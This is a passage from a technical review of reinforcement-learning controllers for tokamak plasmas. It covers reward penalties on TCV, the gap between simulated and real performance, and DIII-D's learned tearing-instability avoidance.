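$$t=\frac{2wL}{V}$$

With a penalty $c$ for each control step of length $\Delta t$, the crossing costs

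$$\frac{2wL}{V\,\Delta t}\,c$$

so doubling the voltage halves the cost. Suppose the band is 100 amperes wide. A current that changes by 5 amperes per step spends 20 steps inside it, while one that changes by 25 amperes per step spends four. Against this, the policy has to weigh the disturbance that a sudden change in one coil causes in the plasma, which costs it some tracking accuracy.

The trained policy behaved as this calculation suggests. As the current in one of TCV's E coils approached zero, the policy requested a high voltage and drove the current through zero quickly. This keeps the real supply from sticking, which happens only when the requested voltage is too low. The policy learned to raise its voltages because the engineers had penalised a range of currents, although nothing in the simulator made low voltages harmful.

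The penalty worked because it encouraged the controller to cross the penalised band quickly, which was also the safe way to cross it. If the supplies had failed on fast crossings instead of slow ones, the same penalty would have made failures more likely. An engineer who penalises a region that the machine must sometimes cross therefore needs to know roughly what goes wrong there, as well as where the region is.

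The published evidence for the effect on TCV is a record of the voltages requested for that one coil. Degrave and colleagues do not report how often coils got stuck when the term was used and when it was not.

### Unequal currents in the ohmic coils

The ohmic circuits work like the primary winding of a transformer, with the plasma as the secondary. A changing current in the ohmic coils induces the voltage that keeps the plasma current going. Conventional tokamak controllers usually reserve these coils for this purpose and use the others to control position and shape. The reward did not include this division, and early policies did not follow it. The coils are positioned so that the E coils can produce the effect of one of the ohmic coils, and the early policies tended to use them that way.

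The plasma responded as intended, so these policies scored well. But the two ohmic coils now carried different currents, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. Degrave and colleagues write that they therefore added a reward in later shots to keep the two currents similar.

This is the only avoidance term on TCV that addresses a problem discovered, according to the paper, after the first deployments. That is consistent with engineers finding such regions by running policies on the machine, but it doesn't show that they had to find them that way. FGE calculates the current in every coil, so the imbalance must have been present in the simulated episodes too. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists monitoring coil current and force limits among FGE's functions, although that function may have been added after these experiments.

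The team monitored each policy's quality in simulation before running it on TCV. If they judged quality by the reward, as their training curves suggest, they would not have seen the imbalance, because the early reward did not depend on it. To catch the problem in advance, someone would have had to work out what forces the simulated coil currents would cause. People who know a machine well might do that routinely for a conventional controller. With a learned controller, it is harder to guess which quantities need checking, because the policy may use the coils in ways that no engineer would have chosen.

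### X-points outside the plasma

An X-point on the boundary is often part of the target shape, but the coils may also produce X-points in the vacuum between the plasma and the vessel wall. These extra X-points may not affect the tracking errors, so training doesn't discourage them unless the reward accounts for them. One that forms close to the plasma can be a problem because a small change in the field may make it the point that sets the boundary.

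Felici describes the avoidance term as based on the distance between the plasma's boundary and each X-point that the experimenters did not request. The simulator computes this distance, and training can reward the policy for making it large. Another term compares the number of X-points in the vessel with the number requested.

The simulator could model this region well, unlike the stuck coils. FGE calculates the magnetic field throughout the vessel and can locate each X-point exactly. The policy doesn't receive these locations, and can detect a forming X-point only as far as the signals from the flux loops and field probes reveal it.

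Degrave and colleagues show the effect of this reward term by comparing two discharges whose policies differed only in whether training had included it. The policy trained with it kept the vacuum free of the unwanted X-points. They give no such controlled comparison for the terms addressing stuck coils and ohmic currents, so the evidence that a term changed what happened on TCV is strongest for the X-point term, though it comes from only one pair of discharges.

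The 2022 paper uses the name "learned-region avoidance" for rewards that discourage badly modelled regimes and coil currents near zero. The rewards for X-points and ohmic currents use the same mechanism, but the paper describes them more broadly, as objectives that designers can add to a policy's goals.

### Limits that end the episode

In the TCV simulations, crossing some limits ended the episode and brought a large negative reward. The program checked these limits 50,000 times a second, five times for every decision of the policy, so the policy could not cross a limit and return undetected between two commands.

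The scale of the rewards explains why the team needed an explicit penalty. A perfect second of control earned 100 points in total, which is at most 0.01 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the reward that a policy could still earn was therefore worth

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.01}{1-0.99}=0.99$$

points at most, even at the very start of the episode. Losing the rest of a discharge would have cost a policy less than one point by the measure used in training. A penalty of 10 points would have been ten times as strong a deterrent.

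Each coil has a maximum current. FGE doesn't model coil overheating and would keep calculating beyond that maximum, so the limit has to come from the machine's specifications. The policy receives the coil currents directly as inputs, which show how close each coil is to its limit. Felici lists a separate penalty for requesting voltages outside the permitted range.

The edge safety factor of a tokamak plasma is the number of times a magnetic field line near the plasma's edge goes around the torus the long way for each turn the short way. A larger plasma current twists the field lines more tightly and lowers this number. When it falls to about 2, the plasma tends to buckle into a helix and disrupt. The simulator, FGE, can calculate the safety factor but can't simulate the buckling, because it assumes the plasma is symmetric around the torus, and a helix isn't. Without a termination condition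 on the safety factor, a policy could have taken a simulated plasma below the limit and kept collecting rewards.

Felici gives distance from the target as another example of a termination condition. An episode ended when the plasma was too far from the target for recovery to be worth simulating.

FGE finds each new plasma state by repeated approximation, and sometimes the approximations do not converge. Felici also lists this failure among the conditions that ended an episode. Nobody has to define the boundary for this condition in advance, because the episode ends wherever the solver fails. Failure happens most readily when an exploring policy tries odd combinations of voltages. Tracey and colleagues mention that such policies reach states at the edge of what is physically plausible, where the solver converges more slowly. But the condition catches only errors that make the solver fail.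 It misses, for example, a simulated power supply that doesn't stick when it should, because the solver still converges.

### Which regions the team knew in advance

Engineers can't write a penalty for a region until they know about it, so every avoided region was "known" before training with that penalty began. Testing the claim that such regions come to light only through repeated deployment requires knowing whether the team learned of each region before it ran its first learned policy on TCV or from a discharge that a learned policy controlled.

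| Avoided region | What the simulator leaves out | When the team recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coil currents above their maximum | Damage to the coil | Beforehand, as an operating limit |
| Low edge safety factor | The instability that follows | Beforehand, as an operating limit |
| States in which the solver fails | A usable answer | During training, automatically |
| Unequal ohmic currents | The effect of the forces on the structure | After earlier shots |
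| Coil currents near zero | The sticking of the power supply | Not documented |
| X-points in the vacuum | Nothing essential | Not documented |

The first two rows are inferred from the nature of the limits, because Degrave and colleagues do not describe the history of either term. Coil ratings come with the hardware, and they cite a textbook for the edge safety factor.

The entry for coil currents near zero is the most frustrating gap, since this is the paper's main example of the method. In one of the published discharges, the same one that illustrates the misuse of the E coils, some coils stuck at zero. The team may have learned of the problem from that discharge or a similar one. It may equally have known for years, since EPFL's engineers had operated TCV long before the project began and any controller that moves a current slowly through zero could have triggered the fault. In that case,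 the team could have learned of the problem by asking the people who maintain the power supplies, without a deployment.

The paper does not explain how the team knew about the regimes it describes as known to be badly modelled. The team could have learned of them from comparisons of FGE with old discharges, from the simplifications in FGE's equations, or from the poor behaviour of earlier learned policies. The TCV experiments therefore include one region that the team dealt with after running policies on the machine, several that it could have listed at the outset, and two whose history is unclear.

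### Zero-shot transfer after several revisions

Degrave and colleagues describe the transfer to TCV as zero-shot because they did not adjust a policy's network after training it in simulation. In a later talk, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, team member Tracey (2023) says that "Deployment mostly just worked!" On the same slide, he reports that the team had needed to iterate on the reward design to achieve stability and upgrade the simulator to obtain a successful policy. Felici, another team member, recalls in a talk a year earlier that it took some trial and error to find one reward function that worked for most cases.

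These accounts are compatible, because "zero-shot" describes a single policy. Over the iterations, the team changed the reward and the simulator, and after each change it trained a new policy, which then ran on the machine without adjustment. For example, the policies trained before the team added the ohmic-coil reward transferred zero-shot, and so did those trained afterward.

In the *Nature* paper, Degrave and colleagues also describe one upgrade to the simulator, FGE. For the experiment with two plasmas, FGE used an older model of the plasma current, designed for steady conditions. For the single-plasma experiments, they replaced it with one that better describes a rapidly changing current. They give the technical reason for the change but do not say whether a failed discharge prompted it.

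Tracey also says little about the iterations on the reward. He lists them under transferring policies to TCV, which suggests that they involved discharges, but some could have been done entirely in simulation. In the part of the talk on reward design, he puts two discharges next to the goal of keeping the plasma alive: 66308, labelled 0.024 seconds, and 66725, labelled 0.55 seconds. They look like an early failure and a later success, though he does not explain them on the slides.

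If so, the work on the machine went on for some time. TCV discharges are numbered in sequence, and the two that tested repeatability are 70599 and 70600, nearly 4,300 after the first of Tracey's examples. Most of the discharges in between must have belonged to other research groups, so we can't tell from the numbers how many deployment cycles the team went through.

Tracey's remark about the reward iterations suggests that training in the simulator did not automatically produce stability. A policy that may choose any shape can choose a stable one, such as the round plasma described above, but most of the experiments prescribed the shape, and some of those shapes were very unstable.

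Training also used measurements from TCV that any discharge under a conventional controller could have supplied, without a learned policy. The team took the ranges for the plasma parameters from experimental data, along with the noise and delay of the simulated sensors. Each episode began from a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier discharge. DeepMind adds that TCV's condition can change from day to day, so even good measurements may go out of date.

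Degrave and colleagues considered training on data from TCV, either by adjusting the policies after each discharge or by using the database of past experiments. They doubted that the database was varied enough. Many combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma, and there is little or no data for a shape that nobody has produced before. Collecting that data requires a policy that can already hold the plasma. The same difficulty limits what deployment can reveal about unknown regions, because a policy that loses the plasma after 20 milliseconds provides only 20 milliseconds of data, all of it from states that a good policy would mostly avoid.

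### No guarantee against disruptions

In simulation, the policies learned to avoid termination conditions that represent disruptions. Degrave and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that the policies avoid disruptions on a real machine. The limit on the edge safety factor, for example, covers one known route to a disruption, but a plasma can disrupt in other ways while every quantity that the simulator checks stays within bounds.

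Physicists outside the team raised related doubts when the paper appeared. In Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, Karel van de Plassche of the Dutch Institute for Fundamental Energy Research called for simulators with detailed physics of turbulence and magnetohydrodynamics, the theory of how conducting fluids and magnetic fields interact. Ghim Young-chul of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology pointed out that a controller must also handle other important unstable events in tokamaks. He also wondered how well the approach would work on machines with superconducting coils, where the current responds to commands with a delay. Such a delay matters most when an instability grows quickly, as it did in the plasma with an elongation of 1.9.

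For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, Degrave and colleagues recommend a protection layer alongside the learned policy. This could be a simpler controller that takes over when something goes wrong, or an interlock that stops the machine when it reaches a limit.

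## The 2023 TCV experiments: better in simulation, worse on the machine

The TCV policies of 2022 kept the plasma's shape within a centimetre or two of its target. A year later, Tracey and colleagues tried to improve on this by tightening the reward, and ran some of the resulting policies on TCV. The tighter reward greatly reduced errors in simulation. On the machine, one of the new policies was less accurate than a policy trained with the ordinary reward, and another was more accurate than its predecessor until the plasma disrupted. The right change to make before the next discharge depends on the causes of these two results, which are not settled.

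### A tighter reward for a simple plasma

In the easier task, the policy took over a slightly elongated plasma and held its shape and 120-kiloampere current for one second. The default reward gave the maximum score of 1 to any error of 0.5 centimetres or less, so reducing the error further did not raise the score. Tracey and colleagues moved the "good" point from 0.5 centimetres to 0 and the "bad" point from 5 centimetres to 2.5. An error of 0.35 centimetres then scored 0.80 instead of 1.

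They trained five policies with each reward. The average shape error in simulation was 0.567 ± 0.221 centimetres with the default reward and 0.201 ± 0.057 with the tight one (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals). They also tried tightening the reward gradually, moving the "bad" point from 10 centimetres to 2.5 over six million training updates. The error was then 0.490 ± 0.196 centimetres, no clear improvement on the default reward. They suspect the critic could not adapt to the changing reward, because the same state earned different rewards at different stages of training.

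For the test on TCV, they compared one policy of each kind with an older one:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV | TCV error divided by simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm | 1.8 |
| New training software, default reward | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm | 2.0 |
| New training software, tight reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm | 4.8 |

The new software halved the simulated error, and most of that gain carried over to TCV. The tight reward halved the simulated error again, but the error on TCV was 24% higher. Tracey and colleagues conclude that reducing the simulated error further would help little on this task, and that work should now focus on narrowing the sim-to-real gap. In his talk that year, Tracey warned against "treating results in simulation as truth".

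### The resistivity hypothesis

The tight-reward policy's error started small and grew during the discharge. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity (how strongly it opposes an electric current) was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the tight-reward policy may have been less robust to such variations. The effect on the coil currents and the rest of the machine would then have built up over time.

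The physics makes this plausible. A more resistive plasma needs a higher voltage to carry the same current, so the current in the ohmic coils has to change faster. If the resistivity is 20% higher than expected, the ohmic current changes roughly 20% more in the same time. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a stray field from the ohmic coils that the shaping coils have to cancel. An unexpected ohmic current would therefore disturb the shape a little at first and more later. But other slow drifts could produce the same pattern.

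A tighter reward may make a policy less robust because of what Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call "simulation optimization bias" in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two policies both have a true score of 0, and the simulator independently misjudges each by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we pick the policy with the higher simulated score, that score will be 0.5 on average. With ten such policies, the average is almost 1, though the true score is still 0. Muratore and colleagues prove that training on a finite sample of simulated conditions overestimates performance in this way even if the simulator's errors average out to zero.

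Their proof assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and a larger sample reduces the bias. The TCV training drew new plasma parameters for every episode, so a small sample was probably not the main problem. Errors shared by every episode may have mattered more. The default reward did not reward gains below half a centimetre. The tight reward did, and some of the resulting gains may have come from a better fit to FGE rather than better control of a plasma.

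Each policy was tested in only one discharge, which is not enough to confirm any of this. The tight-reward policy ran in discharge 77501 and the default policy in discharge 77621, about four operating days later at TCV's average of 30 discharges a day. The machine's condition may have changed in between. Tracey and colleagues do not give the resistivity for the second discharge, so the default policy may have had a plasma that was easier to control. Each policy also came from a single training run, and runs with the same reward can differ a good deal.

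The measurement also casts doubt on the reversal, because the two errors on TCV differ by 0.165 centimetres, well below the typical reconstruction error of about a centimetre. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own errors of 5 to 7 millimetres. The reversal may well be real, since both discharges had the same target shape and used the same reconstruction code, so some of the reconstruction error should cancel. The team would have to repeat both discharges to establish this. If the error typically varied by 0.15 centimetres from one discharge to the next, about seven discharges of each policy would be enough to separate them, which would take half a day on TCV.

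The team could also test the hypothesis without machine time by running both policies in FGE with the resistivity set to the value from discharge 77501. The paper doesn't report such a run. If the tight-reward policy did worse there too, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If it still did better, the cause would have to be something that FGE leaves out or gets wrong.

### Why the tight reward had to come second

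The harder task was the snowflake, in which the policy first creates two X-points far apart and then brings them together. Tracey and colleagues wanted to place the X-points more accurately, so they tightened that part of the reward in the same way as before. They trained five policies by each of four methods:

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Error in plasma current (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
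| Default reward | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Default reward, then more of the same | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Default reward, then tight reward | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Tight reward from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

The third method worked best for the X-points. Extra training explains only part of the gain, because policies given a second training stage with the old reward still had almost twice the X-point error of the third method. Those policies were slightly better at shape and current, which suggests a trade-off, though the differences are not statistically significant.

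The policies trained with the tight reward from the start typically failed to bring the second X-point to the right place, because the tight reward barely changes when an X-point is far from its target. If an untrained policy happens to move an X-point from 10 centimetres to 9 centimetres from its target, its score for that X-point rises by about 0.004 with the default reward but by about 0.00003 with the tight reward, roughly a hundred times less. Random variation between episodes can easily hide such a small change. Progress on the overall shape might have helped the policy find the right configuration, but it barely raised the reward either, because SmoothMax emphasises the worst score.

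In the simple task, the policy started at the target and only had to stay there, so it never had to search. In the two-stage method, the default reward had already guided the policy most of the way to the target before training switched to the tight reward. The very wide intervals in the last row suggest that training with the tight reward from the start sometimes succeeds, but not reliably.

An avoidance penalty could cause the same difficulty if it brings almost every early score close to zero. Adding the penalty after the policy can already hold the plasma may work better, although Tracey and colleagues tested this order only for accuracy.

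### The snowflake that disrupted

On TCV, the new snowflake policy took over at 0.45 seconds, created two X-points 34 centimetres apart and brought them to within 6.7 centimetres. The average X-point error was 1.74 centimetres, compared with 3.66 in the earlier snowflake discharge. The paper's text gives the reduction as 59.7%, but the figures in its table give 52%. In simulation, the error had fallen from 3.46 centimetres with the older policy to 0.27 with the new one. The new policy's error was therefore more than six times as large on the machine as in simulation, whereas the older policy's was about the same in both.

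The plasma disrupted 0.578 seconds after the handover. According to Tracey and colleagues, the policy had trouble keeping the plasma's shape consistent, vertical oscillations grew, and the active X-point, which sets the plasma's boundary, switched back and forth between the two X-points. The error of 1.74 centimetres covers only the period before the policy lost control.

The policy may have entered a region that it should have avoided but that nobody had yet specified, though the paper does not offer this interpretation. In this region, the magnetic flux at the two X-points is so similar that a small disturbance determines which of them sets the plasma boundary. Each switch abruptly changes the shape that the policy is controlling.

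Ryutov's *Geometrical Properties of a "Snow-Flake" Divertor* (2007), which Tracey and colleagues cite, had already described this sensitivity. It calls the exact snowflake "topologically unstable". As the plasma current varies, the snowflake turns into either an ordinary single X-point or two X-points close together. To leave a margin, Ryutov suggests running about 5% more current in the divertor coils than the exact snowflake requires.

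The margin shrinks quickly as the X-points approach each other, so the policy had the least room for error as it reached its target. Around an exact snowflake, the magnetic field grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the flux changes with the cube of that distance. Halving the distance between the X-points therefore cuts the largest possible flux difference between them to an eighth.

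If this interpretation is right, the engineers would have had to move the target as well as add a penalty, because the target itself lay in or near the region. *High-power X-Point Target divertor experiments on the TCV tokamak* (2026) describes a later, conventionally designed TCV controller with an explicit rule of this kind. It keeps a deliberate flux difference between two X-points so that the second one stays in the intended part of the field. Those plasmas had a different configuration, so the size of that difference may not carry over to a snowflake.

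Some evidence counts against this interpretation. The 2022 policy brought its X-points to 6.6 centimetres apart, practically the same distance, with no reported disruption. FGE can also calculate which X-point sets the boundary, so the switching could have occurred in training. Perhaps the new policy placed the X-points so precisely in simulation that by the end of training it rarely had to recover from a switch, while the larger errors on TCV made switches common. In that case, the problem was over-specialisation rather than a missing penalty. Alternatively, the vertical oscillations may have started for some other reason and caused the switching.

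Even if the region was real, physicists already knew of the hazard. The team learned from the discharge that this particular policy could lose control there, which the published theory could not have predicted.

### Choosing what to change next

After a discharge like either of these, engineers have at least three possible diagnoses, and each calls for a different change before the next deployment.

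| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it | Change before the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator parameter was wrong or its range too narrow | Simulating the discharge with the measured value reproduces the error | Correct the value or widen its range |
| The policy was over-specialised | A policy trained with a looser reward does better on the same plasma | Loosen the reward, or stop training earlier |
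| A penalty was missing | Different policies fail in the same region | Penalise the region, and move the target if it lies inside |

The resistivity hypothesis combines the first two. The resistivity was unusual but still within the training range, and the policy may have been too finely tuned to cope with it. Widening the range might help, but a policy that handles more kinds of plasma may be less accurate on each. If a missing penalty caused the snowflake disruption, widening every range might still not prevent another one. Adding a penalty would needlessly keep the policy away from a useful configuration if the cause was over-specialisation.

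Muratore and colleagues developed a rule for when to stop training, which addresses the second diagnosis. During training, they compare the policy with others optimised for different samples of simulator parameters, and use the difference to estimate how far it has overfitted. Policies trained this way worked on two laboratory balancing machines without further training. Like domain randomisation, the rule covers only the parameters that the engineers vary.

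Tracey and colleagues also added the running average of the plasma-current error to the policy's inputs, because a policy without memory cannot calculate it. In simulation, this considerably reduced the lasting error in the current, though the shape errors were slightly larger.

Repeating the discharge in a simulator can narrow down the diagnosis but may not settle it. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, ran a policy on DIII-D that controlled how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. The rotation responded to changes in the target but was consistently offset from it. When they repeated the experiment in their simulator, the policy followed its targets much better. They mainly blame the inputs, which were noisy real-time estimates on the machine and smooth reconstructions in the simulator. But the simulator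 also had no actuator delays, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. They also could not explain a sudden rise in rotation near the plasma's core, even after looking for two kinds of instability that might have caused it.

This difficulty also arises outside reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues use a neural network to choose coil currents and leave the fast control to conventional feedback loops. When their controller balanced an asymmetric plasma less well than an older controller had, they listed errors in the network, the position control and the underlying physical model as possible causes, alone or in combination.

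Data from a single policy also cannot reveal a change in the outcome of an action that the policy never takes, as Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. For example, a shopkeeper who sells out does not learn whether customers would have bought more. Similarly, discharge 77501 does not show how the default policy would have handled that plasma. A physical simulator makes this limit less strict, because correcting the resistivity improves its predictions even for states that the machine never reached. But the simulator does not help with an effect that it omits and the policy never triggers.

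Tracey and colleagues suggest using data from discharges to adjust either the policy or the simulator, but expect both to be difficult because there is so little data. Retraining does now take less time. They cut the training time for one complicated task from about 40 hours to 10 by letting some simulated episodes start partway through the discharge. Starting from an existing policy also sped up training when they moved the target plasma by 2 centimetres, but seemed to slow it down when they moved it by 20.

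## Avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D with a predictor trained on past discharges

The TCV team had too little discharge data to correct its simulator easily. On DIII-D, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), based mainly at Princeton, used past discharges to build the training environment itself. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, they trained a neural network on these discharges to predict an instability called tearing, then used the network to train a policy that avoids it. The network learned where tearing occurs without anyone having to specify it, but this was possible only because tearing had already spoiled many discharges.

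### Why tearing is hard to calculate

The magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the torus on nested surfaces. On a surface where the safety factor, $q$, is 2, a line returns to its starting point after two turns the long way around and one the short way. Where lines close on themselves like this, the plasma's electrical resistance can let them break and reconnect into separate loops called magnetic islands. The plasma then loses energy, and a large island can lead to a disruption. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, describe the island at $q=2$ as the most common type and a significantly disruptive one.

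In the classical theory, an island grows if the index

$$\Delta'=\left[\frac{1}{\psi}\frac{d\psi}{dx}\right]_{x=0^-}^{x=0^+}$$

is positive. Here $x$ is the distance from the surface and $\psi$ is the magnetic flux, so $\Delta'$ measures how abruptly the slope of the flux changes there. But islands can also grow when $\Delta'$ is negative. In a high-pressure plasma, the pressure gradient drives part of the current. A small island started by some other disturbance flattens the pressure, which removes some of this current, and the missing current makes the island larger. A forecast therefore has to account for the disturbance as well as the plasma it occurs in.

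According to Seo and colleagues, calculating tearing stability requires massive simulations that are unsuitable for use during a discharge. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, add that studies of tearing have often reached conflicting results, and that experiments have not validated the use of a physics code to compute $\Delta'$. TCV's simulator, FGE, could not have helped, because it assumes a symmetry that a plasma with islands lacks.

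Under the conditions planned for ITER, the safety factor near the edge is only about 3, which puts the $q=2$ surface close to the wall, and the plasma rotates slowly. An island can then easily lock to the wall and cause a disruption before the controller suppresses it. Seo and colleagues therefore wanted a controller that acts before tearing starts.

### A reward based on predicted risk

The team used magnetic sensor signals to label each phase of the past discharges as stable or tearing. They then trained a network to predict two quantities 25 milliseconds ahead from the plasma state and actuator settings. The first is the normalised pressure $\beta_N$, which measures how much pressure the plasma reaches for a given magnetic field and current. The second, which they call "tearability", is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when tearing is more likely.

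Seo and colleagues leave the details of this network to an earlier conference paper. The training data for a later predictor from the same group shows roughly how much data DIII-D can supply. Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained that predictor on 6,050 discharges, of which 1,476 contained tearing. They sampled the main phase of each discharge every 20 milliseconds, which gave 677,494 time points, or less than four hours of plasma.

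The policy receives five profiles of the plasma (electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure), each given as 33 values from the centre to the edge. It sets the total power of the neutral beams that heat the plasma, and the upper triangularity, which measures how D-shaped, rather than elliptical, the upper half of the plasma's cross-section is. DIII-D's conventional control system turns these two commands into coil currents and settings for eight separate beams.

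The reward depends on both predictions:

$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the tearability and $k$ is a threshold that the team set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. With $\beta_N$ at 2 and $k$ at 0.5, a rise in tearability from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the reward from 2 to −0.01. Most of the deterrent is the loss of the reward for pressure, since the negative part can't go below −0.5. The negative part is still useful because it grows with the tearability, so training favours actions that bring the plasma back towards the threshold.

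Below the threshold, the reward depends only on pressure. Higher pressure usually raises the risk of tearing, so the policy tends to operate near the edge of the avoided region. In the main experiment with $k=0.5$, the estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5 until the end.

On TCV, engineers specified the avoided regions by hand, for example as a band of coil currents or a limit on the safety factor. On DIII-D, they defined tearing and chose how much predicted risk to accept, and the network's predictions determined the boundary. The avoided region consists of every combination of plasma state and actuator settings with a tearability of $k$ or more. Such a region would be hard to specify by hand, because the policy's inputs alone include 165 profile values and higher beam power is not always more dangerous. Seo and colleagues found that in some plasmas, lowering the pressure also raises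 the risk, so increasing the beam power is safer.

Team member Egemen Kolemen attributes the result to learning from past experiments rather than from physics-based models (quoted in Princeton Engineering, 2024). Those experiments included the failures that the network needed as examples. Tearing occurred in about a quarter of the discharges in the later database, so DIII-D lost performance, and sometimes the plasma, in producing these examples.

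This partly supports the claim that such regions are found only through deployment, since the information came from failures on the machine. But the team did not need to train, deploy and retrain a policy to get it, because a record of failures under other controllers was enough to draw the first boundary.

### The experiment and the choice of threshold

The team tested the policies under conditions similar to ITER's, with an edge safety factor of about 3 and little torque from the beams. The paper describes six discharges individually:

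| Discharge | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target $\beta_N$ of 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, target $\beta_N$ of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, $k=0.2$ | Tearing at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, $k=0.5$ | No disruptive tearing before the planned end of the main phase |
| 193281 | Policy, $k=0.7$ | No disruptive tearing before the planned end of the main phase |
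| 193282 | Policy, with 1.8 MW of extra radio-frequency heating | Control of the plasma current failed at 3.1 s; later disruption |

Discharge 193280 also had a higher time-integrated pressure than the stable reference. Discharge 193282 disrupted after a fault in the plasma current control, which Seo and colleagues say was not directly related to the policy. The fault briefly pushed the tearability above the threshold, and the policy brought it back down.

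Every discharge in the session before the policy took control disrupted, except the low-pressure reference. Afterwards, only two did. The comparison is small, because the policy seems to have controlled about six discharges, numbered 193277 to 193282. It also favours the policy, because the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before the policy was due to take over, so a plasma had to survive until the handover to count as controlled. Seo and colleagues argue that one discharge under their controller is worth more than an ordinary data point because it contains many control cycles. Those cycles help show how the policy responds, but each discharge tests only once whether the plasma survives to the end.

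The most cautious policy, with $k=0.2$, failed. It kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds into the discharge. The predictor then indicated an instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy lowered its beam power command. But the power was already at a minimum that the engineers had set to keep the plasma in high-confinement mode. Training had not included this minimum, so the policy had learned to rely on power reductions that the minimum prevented.

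The engineers had set the minimum themselves, but they learned from the discharge how often a cautious policy would reach it. They might have found this out beforehand by adding the minimum to the training environment and simulating several seconds of plasma, although errors in the learned model would have accumulated over that time.

With $k=0.7$, the policy pushed the pressure up early. The tearability rose to about 0.7 after 3.5 seconds and stayed high, yet the plasma survived. One second at that level contains 40 intervals of 25 milliseconds, and if each had an independent 70% chance of tearing, the plasma would almost certainly not have lasted the second. Tearability is therefore better understood as a risk score than as a literal probability, and the right threshold has to be found by experiment.

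Seo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal threshold. Of the three settings, $k=0.5$ gave the best result, but they tried each in only one of these discharges. Team member Rothstein (2024) warns in seminar slides that the same experiment can give different results when the machine is in poor condition, so the ranking could change if they repeated it.

### When the predictor is wrong

A policy can exploit a learned predictor's errors, as it can a physics simulator's, and end up in states where the predictor underestimates the risk of tearing. The problem may be worse with a learned predictor, because it has no equations to constrain it where data are scarce.

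Two features of the training limit this problem. Each training iteration started from profiles measured in a real discharge and looked only 25 milliseconds ahead, so the policy did not learn from long chains of predicted states. The team also restricted beam power and triangularity to ranges consistent with DIII-D's experiments under ITER-like conditions. The policy could still choose an action that nobody had tried with a particular set of profiles. The reward has no uncertainty penalty to discourage the policy from entering states where the network has little data.

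The team later checked whether the controlled discharges lay within the range of the training data, and found that they were neither too close to its centre nor too far from it. This is reassuring, but a combination of inputs can be new even when each input is within its usual range.

They also recalculated the tearability of discharge 193280 after changing the measured electron temperature and density by 10% in each direction. The tearability changed by about 10% and 20% on average, but its trend over time stayed the same. A policy that keeps the estimate just below 0.5 has a smaller margin than that, so an ordinary measurement error could put the plasma above the threshold.

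Another test used 1,000 samples from the DIII-D database. The policy's commands reduced the tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases and raised the pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. These responses were predicted by the same network used to train the policy, so the percentages show that the policy learned to do what it was rewarded for, but they can't reveal errors in the network. The discharges that reached their planned end are better evidence because their outcomes don't depend on the network's predictions.

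Rothstein considers machine learning suitable for keeping a plasma stable in conditions earlier experiments have explored, and for recovering from small deviations. In his slides, he lists extrapolating to new regimes as something it is not good for.

Even familiar conditions can change. Sonker and colleagues built a different learned model of DIII-D and found that its predictions often had significant errors, largely because maintenance and earlier experiments change the machine. They could not retrain the network between discharges, since they had only a few minutes and too little new data. Instead, they fitted a small statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the difference between the predicted and observed time until tearing. Before each discharge, they chose where to aim the microwave heating by maximising

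$$\mu+\alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the corrected prediction of the time until tearing, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, and $\alpha$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The plus sign favours settings about which the model is unsure, because trying them provides more information. An uncertainty penalty would do the opposite.

The method avoided tearing in four of eight discharges, a reported 117% improvement over earlier discharges with the same configuration, which implies an earlier success rate of about 23%. At that rate, four or more of eight discharges would still succeed about 9% of the time, so the improvement is promising but not firmly established. Unlike the 2024 policy, this method corrected its predictions after every deployment. The archive of past discharges provided an initial estimate of where tearing occurs, and new discharges were needed to keep that estimate up to date.

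### PACMAN: a learned warning and a fixed response

The Princeton group has since built PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a common framework for running learned models in DIII-D's control system. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe it in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025). *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports on the version published in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*.

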